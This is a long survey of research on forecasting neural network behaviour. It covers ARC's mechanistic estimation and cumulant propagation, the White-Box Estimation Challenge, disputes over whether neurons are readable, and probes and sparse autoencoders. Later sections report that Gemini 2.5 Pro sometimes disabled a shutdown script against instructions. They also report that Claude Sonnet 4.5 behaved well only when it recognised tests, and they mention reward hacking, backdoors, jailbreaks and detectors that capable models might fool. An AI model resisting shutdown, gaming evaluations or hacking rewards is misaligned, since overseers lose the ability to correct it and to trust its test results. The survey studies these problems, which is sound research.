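The left side is the estimator's squared error, averaged over contexts. The right side is the error expected from running the network on 1/ε² random inputs for each context and averaging the results. If ε is 0.01, the estimator has to be as accurate as 10,000 runs. It must also be mechanistic and take no longer than those runs, up to a constant factor.

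ARC added the context because its first version of the principle had a loophole. Without a context, there is only one average to estimate, so the explanation could just be that number and the estimator could copy it. A 100-bit context gives 2¹⁰⁰ averages, far too many to list, so the explanation has to contain something that helps estimate all of them.

A harder problem is that ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Ordinary sampling already meets the principle's requirements on error and time, so the only new requirement is that the method be mechanistic. ARC's rule of thumb is that a mechanistic method avoids random or pseudorandom sampling, and ARC says its views on particular cases are firm enough to guide research. Researchers can test the principle on individual problems, but they could not prove it in general without a definition.

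The argument for the principle is that a large enough discrepancy must have a reason. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits, and a rough analysis gives an average output of 0.5 when the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. Perhaps several parts of the circuit use the same inputs, which makes them correlated, and an explanation could include this fact. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to list the bits that matter, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations.

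The second case also shows why ARC asks only that a mechanistic estimator match sampling. If there is time for just 512 checks, the estimator does only slightly better than sampling. ARC expects large gains for networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

This is a very bold conjecture. Wu and colleagues point out that it would imply we could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play. ARC has mechanistic methods that compete with sampling on several random problems, including estimating the fraction of inputs that make a random logical formula true, but these problems are far simpler than predicting how often a chess program wins.

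The squared error of sampling after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so its total over all N is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total, which would make it slightly faster than sampling. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this is true for random logical formulas and two other types of problem but false in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof. The result does not refute the original, weaker principle, which requires only that a mechanistic estimator match sampling.

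Even if the principle is true, it guarantees only that a good explanation exists, and someone still has to find it. ARC therefore has a second version, in which one algorithm builds the explanation while another trains the network, and both take about the same time. Training a network safely would then take roughly twice as much computation. The estimator does not check that the explanation is true in either version, whereas anyone can check a compact proof, a short formal argument that a network's accuracy is at least some value. ARC considered requiring such checks, but estimates that they would multiply the estimator's running time by the number of weights, which would be infeasible for a model with billions of them.

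### Cumulant propagation in wide random networks

ARC's best results so far use cumulant propagation, which extends the calculation with ReLU(X) and ReLU(−X) to whole networks. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants describe how groups of three quantities vary together in ways that their averages and covariances do not capture. In a normal distribution, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from normal.

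The method starts from the cumulants of the inputs and works through the network one layer at a time, without running the network on any input. Multiplying by a table of weights changes the cumulants according to an exact rule. The method approximates the effect of the ReLU step using series like the one above. The first-order cumulants at the last layer are the estimate.

A layer of 256 neurons has 256 averages, about 65,000 second-order cumulants, 17 million third-order ones and 4 billion fourth-order ones. The method therefore has to stop at some maximum order K, which is safe only if the cumulants it drops are small. They usually are in a wide random network, except when a cumulant includes the same neuron more than once. For example, a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues calculate such cases separately, and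 track one extra total when K is odd. When they left out these adjustments, making the network wider no longer reduced the error.

They proved how long each method takes to reach a mean squared error of about ε² in a network of width n:

| Method | Running time, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Sampling | n²/ε² |
| Basic cumulant propagation | n²/ε² |
| Cumulant propagation with compressed third- and higher-order cumulants | n/ε², if ε² is at most about 1/n² |

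So the compressed version is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The estimate is for the particular network whose weights the algorithm receives, whereas most earlier theory of random networks describes a typical network of that size.

The proof applies only to MLPs with a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, independent random weights, and normally distributed inputs, and the result holds as the width goes to infinity. ReLU is not a polynomial, so the proof does not cover it, but Wu and colleagues think they could extend the proof to do so.

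Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, estimating the true averages from 17 billion samples per network. The best versions of their method outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the method did worse than sampling once it included fourth-order cumulants. They conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width, so a deeper network would need to be wider too. The comparison counts arithmetic operations, not seconds, and the current code spends most of its time on steps that add little to that count.

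The gain is larger for rare events, which are ARC's main interest. ARC calls estimating their probabilities "low probability estimation". Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in four-layer networks with a test that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They gave cumulant propagation about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. Its typical error was below 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, which that many samples would usually miss. It remained better than the alternatives they tested for probabilities down to nearly one in 57 million.

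An estimate computed from the weights can also guide training, because one can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect it. Training on a mechanistic estimate might teach a model to avoid a disaster that never appears in its data, which ordinary training cannot do. Wu and colleagues tested a simple version in which a network of width 8 learned to imitate a random network of width 16 without seeing any inputs. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as training makes the weights less random.

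### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

If the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is right, its methods should eventually work on trained networks, so it has published some very small ones as test cases. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) describes these networks, which have between 8 and 1,408 weights and are each trained on a simple task. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the list one number at a time, update a few neurons after each, and then output a score for every position. For ARC, explaining why such a network succeeds means giving a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy.

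The smallest of these networks has 10 weights and reads two numbers, so it has to point to the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 times. Its decision depends on the difference between its two scores, which has the form

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers and a₀ and a₁ are positive. The values of a₀ and a₁ differ between six regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four of the regions, the decision is right as long as the correct one of a₀ and a₁ is the larger. In the other two, where the network has to tell nearly equal numbers apart, a₀ and a₁ should be equal, and they are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. The network therefore fails only when the two numbers are almost the same. The geometry gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need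 tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

To judge whether this explanation is complete, ARC uses surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much the explanation leaves to coincidence. A check that was equally likely to pass or fail adds one bit. A match to within 1 part in 2,048 adds 11 bits, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. If the network's accuracy is still surprising given the explanation, that adds more bits. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to choose its weights. For example, if training amounted to picking the best of 2⁴⁰ random candidates, it supplied 40 bits of optimisation, so we should expect 40 bits of apparent coincidence.

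For the 10-weight network, ARC checked the signs of all the weights and the sizes of four of them (14 bits), which of a₀ and a₁ was larger in four regions (4 bits), and how nearly equal they were in the other two (22 bits). ARC thinks the total of 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training, which it did not measure. The analysis also showed how to build a perfect network for the task by setting every weight to 1 or −1.

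Checking every region quickly becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries between parts of the network. The resulting estimate was about as efficient as sampling, and ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network.

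ARC did not manage this for a network with 432 weights, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It found clear roles for five of the 16 neurons. One holds roughly the largest number so far, not counting the latest. Others compare the latest number with the largest of a list that leaves out one number. These maximums help the network find the second-largest number, which becomes the maximum when the largest is left out. ARC used this idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

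But most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the hand-built network. It also had no way to track how its approximations added up. ARC had several readable features and a plausible account of the method, but could not calculate the 95.3% from them. By this standard, the circuits researchers have found in language models are still far from an explanation.

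The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. The method has to work on average over many versions of the network with slightly altered weights, so that a lucky guess does not count. The challenge still seems to be open. A few months after it was issued, ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* described trained networks as hard "even for tiny models", and the successes that Hilton and colleagues reported in December do not involve trained networks.

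### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The contest returned to random networks, where ARC's methods already worked, but less well on deeper networks. Contestants wrote programs that receive a random ReLU network's weights and estimate each output neuron's average within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. AIcrowd, the organiser, said contestants could use any method, including sampling. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

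Sampling did better in the first phase, which used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations on it. *A technique census of Phase 1* (August 2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, helps to explain why. ARC's third-order method was 46 times better than sampling at four layers, but at 32 it was unstable and only 1.3 times better. Each layer adds a small error to the estimated averages, and later layers pass it on without reducing it. Fourth-order cumulants needed more than 122 GB of memory at 32 layers. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* (2026), one team reports that it spent most of its effort on an analytic method. It had misread a table and wrongly believed that this method was winning, and it reports that improved sampling then did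 better.

Some contestants combined the two approaches. If we can calculate the true average of the activations in a middle layer, we can measure how far a sample is from it and correct the final estimate accordingly. According to the census, this reduced one team's error by a factor of 2.4 on networks it had not used for tuning. But the census covers only methods that contestants chose to publish, and those at the top of the leaderboard had published nothing.

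For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to help cumulant propagation. This lowered the ratio of depth to width from 1:8 to 1:64, the same as in the four-layer networks that Wu and colleagues had tested. The result was very different. *Everything we tried* (504aldo, September 2026) describes an entry that ranked about tenth and scored roughly 200 times better than sampling, on a measure that combines error with the amount of computation used. ARC's published third-order algorithm would have used 3.7 times the permitted budget on these networks. 504aldo reduced this to about a quarter of the budget, partly by storing the effects of earlier layers in compressed form. The AI model Claude wrote all the code for the entry, under 504aldo's direction.

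Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and a contestant wrote in a forum post that the winners would be announced on 15 November. The organisers do not appear to have published final results for either phase. Judging by the available scores, neither approach seems better for all random networks, and the ratio of depth to width seems largely to determine which does better. Large language models are fairly wide relative to their depth. GPT-3 had 96 layers and a width of 12,288, a ratio of 1 to 128, although each layer involves several steps. Their depth may therefore be a smaller obstacle than their non-random weights.

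### Obstacles on the way to language models

Cumulant propagation works because the high-order cumulants of a wide random network are small. Training can make them large because it adjusts thousands of weights together to have a joint effect, and a method that drops these cumulants would then miss what the network has learned. ARC has made partial progress on one simple case, a network with a very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. It plans to record summaries of the weights during training and use them as the explanation, but it still has to find an efficient way to add up the long series they produce. Wu and colleagues suggest splitting a trained network's weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a remainder that one can treat as random, but they leave the details to future work.

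*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how the finished system would work. A program would monitor training, detect structure as it forms, and turn it into advice for a mechanistic estimator. The estimator would calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and engineers would train the model to lower it. Monitoring training could help because each step changes the network only slightly, so the explanation might need only a small update each time. Nobody has yet shown that this works, even for a network as small as the one with 432 weights.

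David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has published a series of posts on obstacles in its agenda. Winer replies that the posts predate most of the recent progress and omit much of what ARC now considers central. This is a fair point about their date, but ARC's recent papers still list trained networks among the main open problems.

The estimator also needs a formal description of the inputs. Such descriptions exist for random numbers, board games and simulated physical environments, but not for what people type into a chatbot. For real data, we usually have only a collection of examples, which Wu and colleagues name as an open problem. One could use a second language model to generate the inputs, since its weights define an exact probability for every text, but the estimate would then apply to that model's simulated users, who may differ from real ones.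 Differences between simulated and real use caused most of the largest error in the forecasts for GPT-5.4, and calculating the average more precisely would not have removed them.

If someone solved this problem, the method could help with unfamiliar inputs as well as rare events. A bank could describe lawyers' letters formally and estimate the model's error rate on them before any customer had sent one. The estimate would be an average over such letters, so the bank could not use it to predict whether the model would answer a particular letter correctly.

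The estimate also depends on the detector that decides which outputs count as catastrophic. ARC suggests that a team of language models could investigate each output. It acknowledges that a model more capable than the detector might produce harmful outputs that look harmless. An estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ would then be the probability that the detector flags an output, while the probability of a catastrophe could be much higher. ARC believes that its research can address this too, because a mechanistic explanation might reveal when a normal-looking output has an abnormal cause, but it treats this as a separate problem. The detector also makes the calculation harder, because the quantity to estimate is the detector's average verdict on the model's outputs. The explanation therefore has to cover both the model and the detector, and a team of language models could be larger than the model it checks.

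## Reading the network neuron by neuron

Unlike the Alignment Research Center (ARC), some researchers still hope that people can read a whole network, much as a programmer can reconstruct source code from a compiled program. They would work out what each neuron does, then how neurons form circuits, and finally how the circuits together produce the model's behaviour.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out this plan for InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs. Some of its neurons respond to curves at a particular angle. As the researchers rotated an image of a curve, one neuron gradually became inactive and the neuron for the next angle became active. They could also read the method for detecting curves from the weights, and when they set weights by hand to follow it, the new neurons behaved much like the originals. They argued that claims about circuits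 are testable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. They thought researchers might, with enough effort, break claims about a whole model down into claims of this kind.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The main obstacle was that some neurons seemed to have several unrelated meanings. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues generated images that activated it as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, so they concluded that the neuron was not responding to "some subtle shared feature". They called such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can tell from it which ones matter.

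Olah and colleagues also suggested why such neurons form. One layer of InceptionV1 had a neuron that detected cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They suggested that the network used fewer neurons by storing unrelated features in the same ones, and called this superposition.

A small example shows how superposition could work. Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to store three features, and gives each feature its own pattern:

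A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

To check for a feature, the network multiplies the stored numbers by that feature's pattern, adds the results, and treats a negative total as zero. If only A is present, the total is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so the network correctly detects only A. If A and B are both present, the stored numbers are (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each get a total of 0.5, so both look half as strong as they are. The trick therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together. Someone who watched only the first number would see it change for all three features and might call it polysemantic.

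A list of n numbers has room for only n directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n.

If networks do store features this way, the features that share a neuron may have nothing in common, and studying the neuron reveals little. Researchers would first have to separate the features, which sparse autoencoders are designed to do. In 2023 they seemed to have little alternative. When researchers at Anthropic rated how well a person could explain the neurons of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. An automated study at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

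Replacement networks only approximate the model that researchers want to understand. Shafran, Geiger and Geva, in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, note that sparse autoencoders often do badly in causal tests, which check whether changing a feature has the expected effect. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes another approach, which is to train networks in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections. These networks contained small, readable circuits that were enough to produce simple behaviours, but this approach doesn't help researchers read the models already in use.

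### The car and the cat again

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had taken the wrong approach. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, says that he and his co-authors misread their main examples, and that researchers can study a network's own neurons without separating anything first.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, he now explains the polysemantic neuron as responding to a V shape found on both cats and cars. The 2020 paper ruled out this kind of shared feature. Features that two objects share are also easy to find once one starts looking, so the explanation needs a test on new images, ideally of V shapes that belong to neither a cat nor a car. Olah and colleagues had tested their curve neurons on artificial images in the same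 way.

The car signal among the dog neurons was the only circuit of this kind the team ever saw. Superposition would be useful to the network only if a later neuron recovered "car" from the combination, and Cammarata now reports that none does. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second example.

He also retrained InceptionV1, at the same size and on the same data, with later design improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the retrained one. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, neurons in the smallest versions should have mixed unrelated things the most. Instead, they covered broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network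 had separate neurons for different kinds.

This is good evidence that a network's design affects how readable it is, but weaker evidence about language models, which have to store far more than an image classifier's categories.

### One main job

In most current language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the running list for that token, so a negative activation adds the opposite of what a positive one does. Cammarata calls the two signs poles and counts them separately. He estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

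He acknowledges that the percentages depend on several choices. One is how strong an activation must be to count. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it has more functions under a lower threshold. Another is whether to count similar things, such as similar idioms in two languages, as one. Errors in the tools also affect the percentages. One tool listed unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron because it looked only at earlier text and missed that, in many of those cases, the next word was "boat". In the small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations. He included a single score mainly because early readers wanted one.

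He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts with one pattern and then grows offshoots, which may grow offshoots of their own. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This combination might look random to anyone who saw only the finished neuron, but someone who had watched it develop would see how each step led to the next.

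This makes the neuron easier to explain but not necessarily easier to predict. Someone who knows that the neuron detects "iy" would not expect it to respond to "do it yourself". Researchers know about that response because they looked at the text that activates the neuron, and it may have other unexpected responses to text they have not tried.

### Predicting when a neuron fires

Goodfire's November follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaced much of this judgement with measurements. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model splits each MLP into many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token.

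They first tested how many neurons matter at a time. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In a model with a loss of 1, that increase would lower the typical probability of the correct token from 36.8% to 35.7%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations, roughly the top 3% and bottom 3%.

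They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some had several, such as a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it, which the researchers tested in three ways. A second model that saw only the description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at each token where it was strongly active. Inserting these estimates into a model with that neuron switched off repaired 73% of the damage that such estimates could repair. New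 text written with the help of the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

The last test is the most impressive of the three because it goes beyond text the researchers already had. The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because random text is an easy comparison. The description "mentions of Colorado" would separate passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron responded only to the state's mountains. Prediction is also harder in practice when a neuron fires rarely. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the forecaster is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage. In 1,000 passages, it would predict about 51 firings, and only about one would be real.

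### What a neuron adds to the output

Most studies label a neuron by the text that activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what the neuron then adds to the running list. They interpreted these additions with a tool called the J-lens and checked their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their output to other layers.

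One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the name "John" more likely for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. An automated description of the neuron, based on what activates it, did not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

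The 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so neither directly confirms the other. Cammarata counts the jobs of each pole across the text that activates it, while Shone and Dunlap count individual cases and ask what the neuron contributes. The neuron's contribution is more useful for predicting what a model will write.

They also studied how the model recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. We may therefore be able to read each neuron's contribution, but reading one does not tell us whether the model will recall the fact.

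### Disputes about how much is readable

Cammarata's essay drew excited praise online and some prominent doubts. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Cammarata himself calls it a working hypothesis. Goodfire's November paper partly answers Potts's first objection, because it provides measurements that others can check, but it doesn't answer his second.

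According to the same summary, Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. This could be true even if 90% of neurons have one main job. Knowing what some neurons do may not be enough to calculate how the network behaves, as ARC found with its network of 432 weights.

In a more technical reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's first test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, that number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, which can look like progress towards cleaner networks, but it fell only because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons.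 The number needed also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models.

For someone tracing an answer, the number of unexplained neurons matters more than their share. If 2% to 4% of these 286,000 neurons were as obscure as the least understood ones in Qwen3-32B, about 5,700 to 11,400 would remain unexplained for every token.

inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire's test left out one expert that is active for every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, though this may not apply to the model that Goodfire tested. A check of the 90% estimate itself is still to come.

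Other evidence is harder to compare. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept also respond consistently to other concepts. The activations for each concept fall mostly within their own range, so one neuron might have values near 2 for one concept and near 5 for another. This fits Goodfire's finding that strong activations are the easiest to describe, but it also suggests that a threshold would discard information carried by weaker ones. By contrast, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which came before Cammarata's essay, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues used this result to trace circuits through the neurons directly.

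The two sides may be right about different parts of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that a network working near its full capacity uses something like superposition in the running list, but not in its neurons. All the layers share that list, so the pressure to save space is much greater there. Superposition everywhere would also cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more capacity than superposition saved. If Linsefors is right, labelling every neuron would still leave the contents of the list tangled. Labels for MLP neurons also don't describe attention.

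### From labels to answers

Even with an accurate label for every neuron, researchers would still have to work out what the neurons do together. Nikankin and colleagues came close to having such labels for arithmetic in Llama 3 8B, but their list of rules did not clearly show which sums the model would get wrong.

One reason is that small errors add up. Suppose 1,000 neurons affect whether a model answers "yes" or "no", and "yes" wins by 0.2. If we estimate each neuron's contribution from its description, with an independent error of about 0.02, the error in the total is about 0.02 × √1,000, or 0.63. This is about three times the margin, so the forecast would be wrong almost 40% of the time. The forecast would almost always be right when "yes" wins by 3, but people usually need forecasts least for those questions. Goodfire's 73% comes from estimating one neuron while the rest of the network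 runs normally, so it doesn't measure how quickly errors would build up if estimates replaced every neuron at once.

Researchers could avoid some of this work by grouping neurons into circuits and predicting what each circuit does, but they do not agree on what a circuit is. Olah and colleagues defined it as a set of features and the weighted connections between them. This leaves open what the features are and how weak a connection must be to be ignored. Even their curve detectors had many small weights whose role they did not understand. A contributor to the forum thread *What is a circuit in interpretability* says that different methods of finding features are likely to give different results.

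*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns the idea into formal tests. A circuit should preserve the model's behaviour when it works alone, the behaviour should depend on the circuit, and the circuit should have no unnecessary parts. Circuits that the researchers had built into a model by hand passed the tests. Those that others had discovered in trained transformers met the criteria only to varying degrees, so which of them count as circuits is partly a matter of choice.

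*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) considers the idea that training selects circuits much as evolution selects organisms. That idea leads to very different predictions depending on how one defines a circuit, and the obvious definitions do not seem consistent with one another. The essay concludes that the field needs a clearer account of what computation in a network consists of before it can have a theory of circuits.

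So far, tests of neuron descriptions have mostly checked how well they predict when neurons fire. A description could correctly predict that a neuron for drug doses will fire when a nurse types in a patient's weight, without predicting the dose the model will recommend.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing the neurons of a fine-tuned model with those of the original also helped an auditor find behaviours that the researchers had deliberately trained into it, including backdoors, which appear only in response to a trigger. This is relevant to forecasting rare behaviour, because an auditor could learn what to look for without coming across the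 trigger by chance, though not how often the behaviour will occur.

Unfamiliar inputs are a further problem. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used, and proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. testingthewaters also suggests using the prompt alone as a simple baseline, to check whether an explanation of the neurons helps a reader predict what the model will do any better than just reading the prompt.

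## Predicting behaviour without a complete theory

As a baseline, testingthewaters proposes a reader who sees only the prompt. This reflects a wider doubt about whether detailed explanations of a network are worth the effort. Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed course after comparing its main method with a simple alternative, and Anthropic's team has since moved in a similar direction. Both now look for partial tools that help with a particular task, even if nobody can explain the rest of the network. Other researchers ignore the internals and use a model's past answers to predict when it will succeed.

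### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is one of the simplest tools for reading activations. Suppose a company wants to detect harmful requests. Engineers label several thousand requests as harmful or harmless, run the model on them, and record the activations at one layer, for example at the end of each request. They then choose a weight for each activation, plus a constant b, so that

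p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

is close to 1 for harmful requests and close to 0 for harmless ones. Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and w · h is the weighted sum. Suppose there are only two activations, w is (2, −1) and b is −1. Activations of (2, 1) then give a probability of 88%, and activations of (0.5, 1) give 27%. The probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model.

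In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this task to test sparse autoencoders, the replacement networks that split activations into features. They trained one kind of probe on all the activations of the open model Gemma 2 9B and another on a few autoencoder features. The training data included four jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get around a model's safeguards, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as counting the words in a dangerous question. The final test drew on different sources and included two new jailbreaks and new types of these harmless requests.

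On the new data, the ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. The researchers had expected the autoencoder probes to do better, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data. No single autoencoder feature was enough to fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones.

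The autoencoders did help find a flaw in the data. Only the harmless requests included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. Smith and colleagues fixed such flaws before the comparison, which probably made the linear probe look better. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could also detect such flaws, and that autoencoder probes did not consistently beat simple baselines.

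One possible reason is that the autoencoders miss most of the real features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four found only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) still defend autoencoders, arguing that they may be poor at detecting a concept researchers already have in mind but are especially good at revealing concepts nobody thought to look for.

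The linear probe's success was also limited to classifying the user's request. The label stayed "harmful" whether or not the jailbreak worked, so the probe did not predict whether the model would comply. A probe shows that activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers have to change the activations to find that out, as Wen and colleagues did with the carry in addition.

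Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect an internal signal of reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by cheating. The probes work while the model is running, so an operator could stop it before it finishes. A warning about one run doesn't let the operator predict how often a new model will cheat.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

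Smith and colleagues did not think their result was enough to abandon autoencoders, but several other groups had found similar problems, and the team made autoencoder research a lower priority. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change. The team had stopped trying to reverse engineer whole networks and would judge its methods by how well they solved specific problems relevant to AI safety.

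The team gave several reasons why full reverse engineering still seemed far from achievable. Features may be in superposition across several layers as well as within one. Replacement networks still make significant errors, with no sign that these will disappear. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts often compensate, which hides what the disabled part did. Models' work also increasingly spans long chains of thought, conversations and calls to other software, so an explanation of one pass through the network covers only a small part of what they do.

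The team recommends measuring progress with "proxy tasks", tasks on current models that stand in for a problem expected in future ones. For example, a researcher might try to find a hidden goal that colleagues have trained into a model, or predict which change to a prompt will stop some unwanted behaviour. The team advises trying the simplest methods first.

Its own example concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal. The model was told that it would shut down if it asked for the next problem, but it could disable the shutdown script, and it sometimes did so even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, without looking at its activations, and concluded that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. They predicted that a clearer instruction would stop this behaviour, and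 when they wrote that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

In another case, researchers did need to look inside the model. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, its rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, a method called steering, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

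The 0% was clearly a poor forecast of how the model would behave outside tests. It is harder to judge whether 8% was a good one, because changing the activations may have had other effects on behaviour. DeepMind's team calls this a core difficulty with such experiments.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that over the past year the team has shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic research, but it also studies how models think at more than one level of detail.

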